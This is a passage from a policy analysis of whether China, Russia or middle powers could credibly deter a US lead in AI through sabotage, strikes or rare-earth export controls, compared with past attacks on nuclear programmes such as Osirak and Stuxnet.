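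The means of attack can matter as much as the damage. In survey experiments reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack with the same effects. If officials react similarly, China could ruin a training run through a network and face milder retaliation than if it bombed the building. But the experiments measured public reactions to hypothetical attacks, and a government that had just lost its most important AI project might be less forgiving.

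China could credibly threaten limited harm to American interests outside AI, especially where it could stop short of war. Whether it could withstand the American response depends on how far the United States chose to escalate. Because nearly all of these threats are threats of punishment, they deter less as the stakes rise. For example, a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept the loss of a base on Guam.

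### Adding nuclear risk

In his IAPS article, Delaney lists China's options in order of severity, from cyberattacks on training runs, through covert sabotage, assassinations and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions. He thinks China is much less likely to choose the more severe options. A nuclear explosion high above the United States would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. Delaney cites the view that a small number of such explosions could set American AI back by years.

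China lacks the conventional reach to destroy most American compute quickly, so it could do this only with nuclear weapons. The United States would probably respond in kind, and the ratio of surviving chips would then hardly matter. China could not bear that exchange, so a deliberate threat to start it would be hard to believe. China could more plausibly threaten to let a crisis become dangerous, which would turn the dispute into a contest over who will accept more risk.

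### How likely China is to accept an exchange

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China did expect this, he estimates about a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. Together, these estimates imply about a 42% chance that China both fears American superintelligence and seriously damages the American effort.

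That looks high given the exchanges above. Delaney's definition includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, whose consequences China could bear. But these would have to cause six months of delay, which probably requires keeping access to American systems through several attacks. Conventional strikes could cause a longer delay, but China lacks the reach and would suffer more from the reply. Delaney himself considers a strike on civilian AI projects far outside current norms and doubts that Chinese institutions would easily begin one.

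Hendrycks and Khoja expect this reluctance to weaken as superintelligence comes closer. They argue that a state facing a rival's exclusive control of it could easily justify sabotage to its own public and to other governments. They may be right about sabotage by itself, but the losses from an American reply would be harder to justify, particularly if the Chinese public had never heard of the danger their government claimed to be preventing.

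A war over Taiwan would change the calculation, and Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would then seem less outlandish. Suppose China's loss of 30 from a strike consists of 20 from going to war with the United States and 10 from additional American retaliation for an attack on US territory. Once the war has begun, China has already lost the 20, so only the 10 should influence its decision. A three-year delay with an expected benefit of 13 would not justify starting the war, but it would justify adding data centers to the target list. The loss from the additional retaliation might be far greater than 10, though, since attacking the American mainland would be a serious escalation even during a war in Asia.

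The threat to American data centers is therefore most believable in a conflict that started over something else. It is less useful for deterring AI development in peacetime, and the MAIM proposal depends on that deterrence.

### If Russia is behind

Russia has almost no AI compute to lose, so the United States could not retaliate for Russian sabotage by slowing down a competing Russian AI project. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects because it cannot otherwise compete. Russia would not be giving up a chance of winning the race by attacking.

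The United States would have to reply with force against other targets or with economic pressure. Western governments have already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, which leaves them fewer new ones to threaten. An attack on Russian forces or territory would risk retaliation from a state with more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Russia can therefore make a severe American reply dangerous for both sides, and the United States might decide that small acts of sabotage did not justify the risk.

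What Russia would gain is less clear. A country with frontier labs can use a delay to catch up, but Russia would still be as dependent on foreign AI after three years. Stopping the Americans would also help China, which might treat Russia better than the United States would but would still be the dominant partner. A delay would be worth more to Russia if it could use the time to negotiate security guarantees or protect its nuclear forces against new weapons.

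Russia's position depends on its nuclear arsenal keeping its value, but LawAI, a law and AI research institute, is unsure whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If Russian leaders shared that doubt, they would want to make their threats early, while their weapons were still certain to work.

Russia could threaten low-level sabotage more believably than China could, because it has less to lose and the United States has fewer good replies. A Russian threat to openly destroy American data centers has the same problem as a Chinese one. Russia has no AI industry for the United States to hit, but the United States could retaliate in other ways.

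### Smaller nuclear states and middle powers

The French strategist Pierre Gallois argued during the Cold War that a small nuclear force could protect a middle-sized country from a superpower. France's force would only need to do more damage to the Soviet Union than conquering France would be worth. This "proportional deterrence" works because the attacker has little to gain.

A small state's nuclear threat deters AI development much less well than it deters conquest, because the value of superintelligence has little to do with the size of the country making the threat. Suppose the state could inflict 100 worth of harm on the United States. Any chance of retaliation above 30% would deter an American government that valued conquering the country at 30, but even certain retaliation would not stop it from pursuing an AI lead it valued at 500. Retaliating would also bring about the small state's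 own destruction, and hardly anyone would expect it to accept that over a data center on another continent.

States without nuclear weapons have even fewer ways to act alone. In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues argue that middle powers can neither compete in a race between superpowers nor stop it through unilateral pressure. Their security would depend on a superpower winning without a major war, keeping control of its AI and then choosing to respect their sovereignty.

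Some of these countries control things the leader needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. The Netherlands could threaten to stop sales and maintenance of the machines. Doing so would affect the supply of new chips but not the chips already in American data centers. ASML also depends on the United States, because it makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. The Netherlands and South Korea also rely on American military protection, which Washington could reduce in response.

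A group of countries could share the damage from the leader's retaliation. Suppose ten states would each gain 10 from stopping a dangerous project, and the leader's reply would do 40 worth of damage in total. No state would act alone, because it would lose 40 to gain 10, but if all ten acted together and split the damage equally, each would lose 4 and gain 10. In a companion paper, Amadori and colleagues develop this approach and propose an agreement that middle powers could begin without the superpowers.

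The leader could respond best by breaking up the group. If it directed its whole response at one member, that country would lose 40 while the other nine lost nothing, giving it a strong reason to leave. To keep it in, the members would need to promise compensation in advance, and the targeted country would have to believe they would pay. Each government would also be tempted to let the others act, since it would benefit from a halt whether or not it took part.

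A smaller state already at war, like Iran in 2026, can make believable threats against nearby data centers because it has less to fear from further retaliation.

### The United States facing a Chinese breakthrough

If a Chinese lab made a breakthrough and overtook its American competitors, the United States would be behind in AI but might still have seven times China's compute. It could then accept an exchange in which both countries lost data centers. At the late-2026 shares, if each country lost 5 units of compute, the American compute advantage would rise from 7.2 to 1 to 13.4 to 1.

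A country that took the lead with a seventh of the compute would probably have done so through better algorithms, which would survive if its data centers were bombed. The United States might also find out too late, since Harithas thinks it might not discover major Chinese advances until one to two years after they happened. Stealing the breakthrough would make more sense than bombing, because American companies already have the chips to exploit it.

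Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers this case in the August 2026 CNAS report. The report divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI does not arrive as a distinct, observable event. Washington might then not know whether an attack would prevent Chinese AGI or hit a country that already had it.

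Two of the nine recommendations, the scenario exercise and the preparations to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI, deal with intervention. Stokes also wants better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of performance thresholds in frontier models, without which no government could choose when to intervene. Stokes further recommends creating diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

Press coverage focused on military strikes, with varying accuracy. Collins's TechRadar headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), presents bombing as what Stokes told the government to do. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is more accurate, because Stokes asked officials to consider strikes as one option among several. CNAS's summary and list of recommendations do not mention strikes.

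The report does discuss strikes, however. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes its statement that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes includes preventive strikes before China has AGI among the possibilities. He says agencies would need to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He appears to recommend planning for strikes and rehearsing the decision, while leaving open whether the United States should carry them out.

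At an online event in early September, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, objected that striking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness."

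Stokes is less worried about sabotage. Wilkins quotes the report as suggesting that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." This view fits what Kreps and Schneider found about public opinion. The argument applies equally to China today, so an American official who accepts it should expect Chinese leaders to find it persuasive too.

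In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants in six runs of a simulated White House meeting faced a similar crisis. They learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and they had to recommend a response to the president. This scenario gives the United States an unusually clear warning, with a budget and a date. An exercise on intervention would also need to cover the harder case in which analysts disagree about how far China has got.

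The Chinese reaction to Stokes's report suggests what losses the United States would have to bear. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote that if American forces attacked Chinese data centers, China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific, including with missile attacks on the American mainland, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu and Stokes do not speak for their governments, but Hu's threat shows how quickly an exchange that favors the United States in compute could turn into one that doesn't. China could also use conventional forces to hit American bases in the region or blockade Taiwan.

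The United States could therefore make a more believable threat against Chinese data centers than China could against American ones, but a strike would still risk war with a nuclear power for a delay of uncertain length. Theft would carry less risk and could close the gap completely. Stokes thinks China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify it "legally and normatively". He also notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organized themselves to steal technological secrets, so the government would have to start preparing well before a Chinese breakthrough.

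## Using economic retaliation: rare earths against chips

China has already retaliated openly against American measures aimed at its AI industry by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. In 2025 the United States suspended one of its rules as part of a settlement. These episodes are evidence about r, the leader's estimate of whether its rival will act.

China dominates the supply of these minerals. Several of the 17 metals known as rare earths go into the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining above 90%. China also produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after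 Nvidia saga* (2026).

| American measure | Chinese response | Days between | Chinese measure at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2024: wider chip controls | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for military buyers |
| April 2, 2025: tariffs on most imports | Export licenses for seven rare earths | 2 | In force |
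| September 30, 2025: controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Rare-earth controls that reach goods made abroad | 9 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| November 16, 2026: controls on remote access to chips | Threat of countermeasures | 1 | None announced |

### From chip controls to a minerals ban

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips on October 7, 2022, with controls on the chips, the equipment that makes them and supplies for supercomputers. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, expanded these restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

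China started requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium in August 2023. On December 3, 2024, the day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls again, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. The ban also covered antimony and superhard materials. The same clause ordered stricter checks on graphite buyers, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025).

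The economic harm was modest. Shortly before the ban, the US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt to Chinese gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion. That is less than the roughly $5 billion a one-gigawatt data center would lose by opening a year late. The ban did not persuade Washington to withdraw its chip controls.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

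The rare-earth licenses were much more effective. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published *Announcement No.18 of 2025* on April 4, and it took effect the same day. It required a license to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium, along with many of their alloys, compounds and magnets. Unlike the gallium ban, it applied to buyers in every country.

Within a month, the European price of dysprosium roughly tripled. According to Chinese customs figures, magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had too few magnets. The law firm CMS, in *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, describes slow approvals and delays at several European manufacturers, whose governments had no part in the dispute.

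The United States retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet-engine technology to China. Both governments relaxed their restrictions after talks in London in June. In July, Washington also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, after blocking those sales in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the agreement on magnets. If his account is right, China had used its minerals to obtain AI chips.

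The next round began on September 30, when BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its controls to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. China announced new controls on October 9, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that they also included a 50% ownership rule.

The most ambitious of them was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). A company outside China would need Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, chipmaking materials and parts if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China would refuse applications for military uses in principle. It would decide case by case on items for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, which include all leading AI chips, and on items for AI research with potential military uses. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, these technical thresholds are almost identical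 to those in American chip controls.

Notice 61 is the closest China has come to threatening the supply of AI chips. If the ministry had refused most applications, it could have slowed chip production worldwide, which would have been denial as well as punishment. But it would also have reduced China's own supply of Nvidia chips. China suspended the part covering foreign-made goods before it was due to start on December 1, 2025, so nobody knows how well Beijing could have enforced it.

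### The truce and the return of chip sales

President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended six of its October notices on November 7 and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony two days later, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On November 10, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and measures against China's shipping industry, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that China also agreed to end investigations of American chip companies.

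The White House presented this as a larger Chinese retreat than it was. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China promised general licenses, which spare a buyer from applying for each shipment. But it kept the April licensing system, so it could slow exports again without announcing anything.

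In January 2026 the United States loosened its own controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a presumption that it would refuse licenses for certain chips and introduced case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of each product to China cannot exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The allowance for a model would stop growing once American customers moved to a newer one, so the chips China received in the largest quantities would tend to be ones that were no longer the best.

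The change gave China a way to get more compute, but it is weak evidence that the mineral threat worked, because there were other possible reasons for it. Nvidia had lobbied to sell more chips in China, and some American officials thought such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### When the suspensions fell due

Both governments renewed the main parts of the truce on November 9, 2026, but only for two months. China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls until January 10, 2027 (Reuters in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States extended its pause on the Affiliates Rule to the same date (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). If either side doesn't renew its pause, the other can retaliate by letting its own restrictions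 return.

A week later, the United States filed a new chip rule, which took effect on November 19. Earlier controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying many advanced chips but not from renting them in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) requires exporters to get a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licenses for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies there if they meet reporting requirements.

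The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. At the efficiency assumed for the earlier training-run limits, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

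The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by The Straits Times, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. If the United States closed off both sources completely, China would have only about 60% of the compute in that forecast, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be about two-thirds higher (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). An attack that destroyed 40% of China's compute would change the ratio by the same amount. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because BIS can grant licenses and some companies will evade the rule.

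The day after the United States filed the rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion."

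Beijing could have carried out the threat by doing nothing, because its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end on November 27. Instead, on November 24, it extended the suspension until January 27, 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users remained in force.

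Chinese analysts described this as patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was waiting to see what the United States would do and still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further. Xi also had reasons to avoid a fight, including a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and good personal relations with Trump. Trump had just helped Jensen Huang, a supporter of chip sales to China, return as Nvidia's chief executive.

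The timetable also gives Beijing a reason to wait. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February, to obtain a license. Beijing will not know how much compute it has lost until the United States starts granting or refusing these licenses. But both Chinese suspensions expire before then, so Beijing will have to decide without that information whether to renew them.

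The new rule is still evidence against the strength of the Chinese threat, because Washington issued it knowing that Beijing could restore its mineral controls. The threat may have discouraged other measures that Washington never announced. However, China's restraint could lead American officials to lower their estimate of r next time.

### Why Washington believed the threat in 2025

The mineral controls had already hurt American companies before the October negotiations, so Washington knew China was able and willing to use them. Threatening to use them doesn't make China's refineries less useful, whereas threatening to use secret access to a lab's network could alert the lab to it. The ministry also publishes its orders, which makes clear who is responsible and what the demand is.

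China can start an export cutoff quickly and, just as important, can end it. Suppose the cutoff costs China 1 a month, and China sees a 50% chance of winning a concession worth 10 within three months. Its expected benefit is 5. Its cost is at most 3, because it can resume sales after three months if the Americans have not given way, so the execution condition holds. A government that launches a missile, by contrast, takes on most of the risk at once.

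A closed car factory is expensive for the United States, but it kills nobody and gives Washington little reason to respond with force. The US restrictions of May 2025 show that Washington will retaliate economically, but China could expect to withstand the economic damage, and both sides were able to reverse their measures within weeks.

The Straits Times credits the Chinese controls with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. This was compellence, which Schelling considered harder than deterrence. It succeeded partly because the United States gave up little by complying. Suspending the Affiliates Rule did not require American companies to close a data center or delay a model.

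### Where the leverage runs out

Mineral controls do the most damage when they surprise buyers who hold little stock. Suppose the United States would lose 1 unit for each month of a ten-month Chinese export ban in which its manufacturers had no stock left, and Washington sees an 80% chance that China would respond to an American measure with such a ban. If manufacturers hold no stock, the expected loss is 8 units, enough to deter a measure worth 3 units to the United States. If they hold seven months of stock, the expected loss falls to 2.4 units, and the United States goes ahead.

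Gallium is easy to store because the United States uses only around 20 tonnes a year. Rare-earth magnets are harder to stockpile because they come in many shapes and grades, and a manufacturer has to predict which ones it will need. China can also refuse to license exports beyond a customer's normal purchases, which makes it difficult to build a reserve after a dispute has begun.

Each time China uses the threat of restricting rare earths, it encourages buyers to find other suppliers. The United States signed critical-minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand in October 2025, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Japan began trying to reduce its dependence after China restricted its supplies in 2010, but more than a decade later it still bought around 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. China therefore has leverage for some years, but because that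 leverage will shrink as buyers find other suppliers, it has less reason to save the threat for a distant emergency.

The controls also hurt Chinese companies. Magnet makers lose orders, and foreign customers may redesign their products or move production to avoid depending on China again. Restrictions that apply worldwide also anger countries whose cooperation Beijing wants. China could spare those countries by targeting only the United States, but American buyers could then obtain the minerals through third countries. Notice 61 would have closed that route, but it would also have drawn almost every country into the dispute.

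The most serious limit of a mineral ban is that, like other punishments, it deters less as the stakes rise. It could make Washington give up a trade rule, but probably not an AI lead that it expected to be decisive. The record broadly fits this, since Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule but kept its main controls on the most advanced chips. The chip sales it allowed in 2025 and 2026 suggest it did not regard every advanced chip as decisive. A president who came to expect lasting dominance from AI would probably be less willing to allow such sales in exchange for rare earth magnets.

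If the United States were behind, it could threaten to cut off chips and chipmaking equipment, but it already withholds many of them from China. It would have to threaten to withhold what it still sells, or offer to lift existing controls in exchange for Chinese restraint.

### An AI lead or a trade dispute?

There is a good case that China was retaliating against the American effort to stay ahead in AI. Harithas argues in his CSIS paper that chip controls are really about AI, because they restrict China's compute while American industrial policy expands the supply at home. The November 2026 rule supports this. According to its text, the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced "Super Intelligence" models, which is now the US government's official term for AI models. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*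 (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race." On this reading, China has already shown that it will punish attempts to widen the gap.

The other reading is based on what set off each response. The April 2025 controls followed tariffs, and the October controls followed a rule that affected companies in many industries. Even the gallium ban was a response to restrictions on what China could buy, and China did not attach a demand that American labs slow down. American companies repeatedly released stronger models and opened larger data centers during these years, and China has not cut off minerals in response to either. Its official complaints about the November rule concern normal trade and the rights of Chinese companies.

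The trade reading fits the sequence better. China has used minerals to resist American restrictions and to get more chips, which could narrow the gap by strengthening its own AI industry. Forcing the United States to hold back its AI industry would be a much larger demand, which American officials would find harder to verify and more damaging to meet. Because an export rule has a text and a date, both governments know when it begins and what withdrawing it would mean, which they would not know for a dangerous advance inside an American lab.

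The episodes therefore justify a fairly high r for Chinese economic retaliation against new trade restrictions, though November 2026 is a reason to lower it somewhat. They are much weaker evidence of how China would respond to an American project that came close to superintelligence. China has not yet threatened, for example, to make gallium exports conditional on the size of an American training run.

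## Comparing the threat with past attacks on rivals' programmes

No state has yet attacked a rival to stop it from building more advanced AI. But many have considered attacking a rival's nuclear program, and their decisions are a useful check on the earlier estimates of s, B and C.

### How often states have attacked

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They left out targets that already had nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states.

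FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalog of replications, reports that another team used the original data and code and got the same coefficient for past fighting (2.845, with a standard error of 1.006). This makes a computing error unlikely, but the result still depends on how Fuhrmann and Kreps decided which discussions were serious.

An American attack on Chinese AI fits the profile of past attacks better than a Chinese attack on American AI. The two countries fought in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is an autocracy. Fuhrmann adds in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that every nonnuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic. Many of the attackers were democracies, however, and Chinese leaders may not find autocracies more frightening than democracies. The finding about retaliation gives more support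 to the credibility of a Chinese threat, because it suggests that frightened governments will accept heavy losses. But no target in the sample could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States could.

Governments have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme much more often than they have done it. By 2012, Israel had carried out the only two peacetime strikes, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. Fuhrmann's survey describes about ten other cases in which a government considered an attack but held back. India, for example, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Governments therefore attacked in about one in six of the known cases. The true rate is probably lower, since some abandoned plans are still secret.

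Some of the governments that held back lacked the means to attack alone. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Libya wanted to hit the Israeli reactor at Dimona in return. Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither was interested.

Attackers that did strike usually hit something but gained little time. The Belfer Center's *Preventing Proliferation Consequences and Alternatives to Using Military Force* lists nine attacks and campaigns from the Second World War onward and counts the targets as destroyed in six. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that the peacetime ones caused modest delays. The wartime ones were less effective, because attackers missed or did not know where the important facilities were. The strikes that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when they are hardest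 to justify under international law. An attacker that wanted to slow American AI by destroying chip factories would face the same problem.

### The main cases

| Case | Stronger side | How the target could retaliate | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 (no attack) | United States, by far | Against Taiwan or American bases in Asia | Four or five years expected | Tested a bomb in October 1964, then acted cautiously |
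| Soviet Union and China, 1969 (no attack) | Soviet Union, by far | With a huge army and a few nuclear weapons | None | Returned to border talks and put its nuclear forces on alert |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Weakly, since it was fighting Iran | Disputed | Began a secret weapons program |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Israel | With missiles, which it did not use | Lasting | Bulldozed the site |
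| Stuxnet and Iran, 2009–10 | Attackers | With cyberattacks and allied militias | Almost none to two years | Added centrifuges and trained hackers |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, June 2025 | Attackers | With missiles | A few months to two years | Fired on Israel and an American base, and shut out inspectors |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2026 | Attackers | With missiles and drones | Too early to judge | Attacked Gulf states, including data centers |

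### Two attacks on China that never came

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s, and he mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that his administration explored ways to stop China's programme. It sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, which Moscow refused, and the CIA studied dropping Taiwanese sabotage teams. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

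Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then assessed whether an attack made sense. In a 1963 study he concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the real balance of power in Asia. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the Americans might not have found all the targets. In the execution condition, B was small, s was doubtful and C could be large.

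President Johnson was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and suspected that a site at Baotou contained the reactor that would produce the plutonium. The site made nuclear fuel components, and the bomb that China tested in October 1964 used enriched uranium. By then Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation with China. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

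The United States therefore chose not to attack a country that had no nuclear weapons, even though an attack was expected to cause a delay near the top of the range estimated for strikes on AI compute. One reason was that its analysts no longer believed the rival's success would be a disaster. Chinese officials who doubt that language models lead to superintelligence have the same reason to leave American AI alone.

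The Soviet Union achieved more in 1969 by threatening China without attacking. Chinese troops had ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island in March, and Moscow responded by offering to negotiate and hinting that it might use nuclear weapons on China's nuclear sites. Beijing dismissed both the offers and the hints. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) traces Beijing's change of mind to August 27, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. Chinese leaders apparently reasoned that Moscow wouldn't have asked if it were bluffing. When Moscow proposed talks again a few weeks later, they agreed.

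Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, and it suggests a way to raise r. If China quietly asked other governments how they would respond to an attack on American data centers, that might alarm Washington more than a public warning would. But the Soviet Union was overwhelmingly stronger than China and asked only for negotiations, whereas China would be asking a stronger country to hold back its most valuable industry.

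The threat also frightened Beijing more than Moscow probably intended. Mao and other leaders fled the capital in October, fearing the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. Moscow gained little from the negotiations, which took more than a decade to produce a conclusive settlement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino-Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

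### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

Israel's 1981 raid achieved its immediate aim of destroying Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq did not retaliate, and France refused to help its nuclear programme again.

Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and reached a more mixed verdict. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also led Iraq to start a covert weapons program. Ten years later Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. If that history is right, Israel's attack delayed Iraq's nuclear capability but strengthened its motive to acquire one.

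The 2007 raid on Syria went better for Israel. The reactor at al-Kibar was not yet running, and Syria bulldozed the ruins and made no known attempt to rebuild. Few governments condemned the raid. The United States, the stronger of the two possible attackers, had refused Israel's request to bomb the reactor, even though it was an easy target and Syria had little power to retaliate. President Bush later wrote that the bombing would have been "no sweat" but that an attack without warning would have caused "severe blowback."

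In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests an explanation for the difference. A state that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive, and its suppliers may abandon it. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its leaders are more committed to doing so, so an attack may speed up the program. In AI, the United States is at the advanced end of this range. It designs its own chips, trains its own researchers and has the money to replace what it loses. Taiwan, the supplier it most depends on, would not want to stop supplying it.

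### Sabotage, strikes and war against Iran

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for covertly sabotaging a training run. The malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. Iran replaced them within months.

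Officials in the Obama administration estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), however, Ivanka Barzashka argued that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during that period and that Stuxnet may have helped the programme by exposing its weaknesses. The attack did not lead to war, though American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks. Stuxnet therefore supports the view that a state can carry out covert sabotage without provoking intolerable retaliation. It is weaker evidence that sabotage achieves much, since two technically superior countries needed years of preparation to cause a delay that experts still dispute.

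In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli or American attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because neither country had fought an open war with Iran. Israel and Iran exchanged direct fire twice in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Nine days later the United States joined the attack and bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Fuhrmann and Kreps had also warned that Iran's dispersed facilities and trained workforce would limit what bombing could achieve. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. It then suspended cooperation with the inspectors,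 which further reduced what the attackers knew about its programme.

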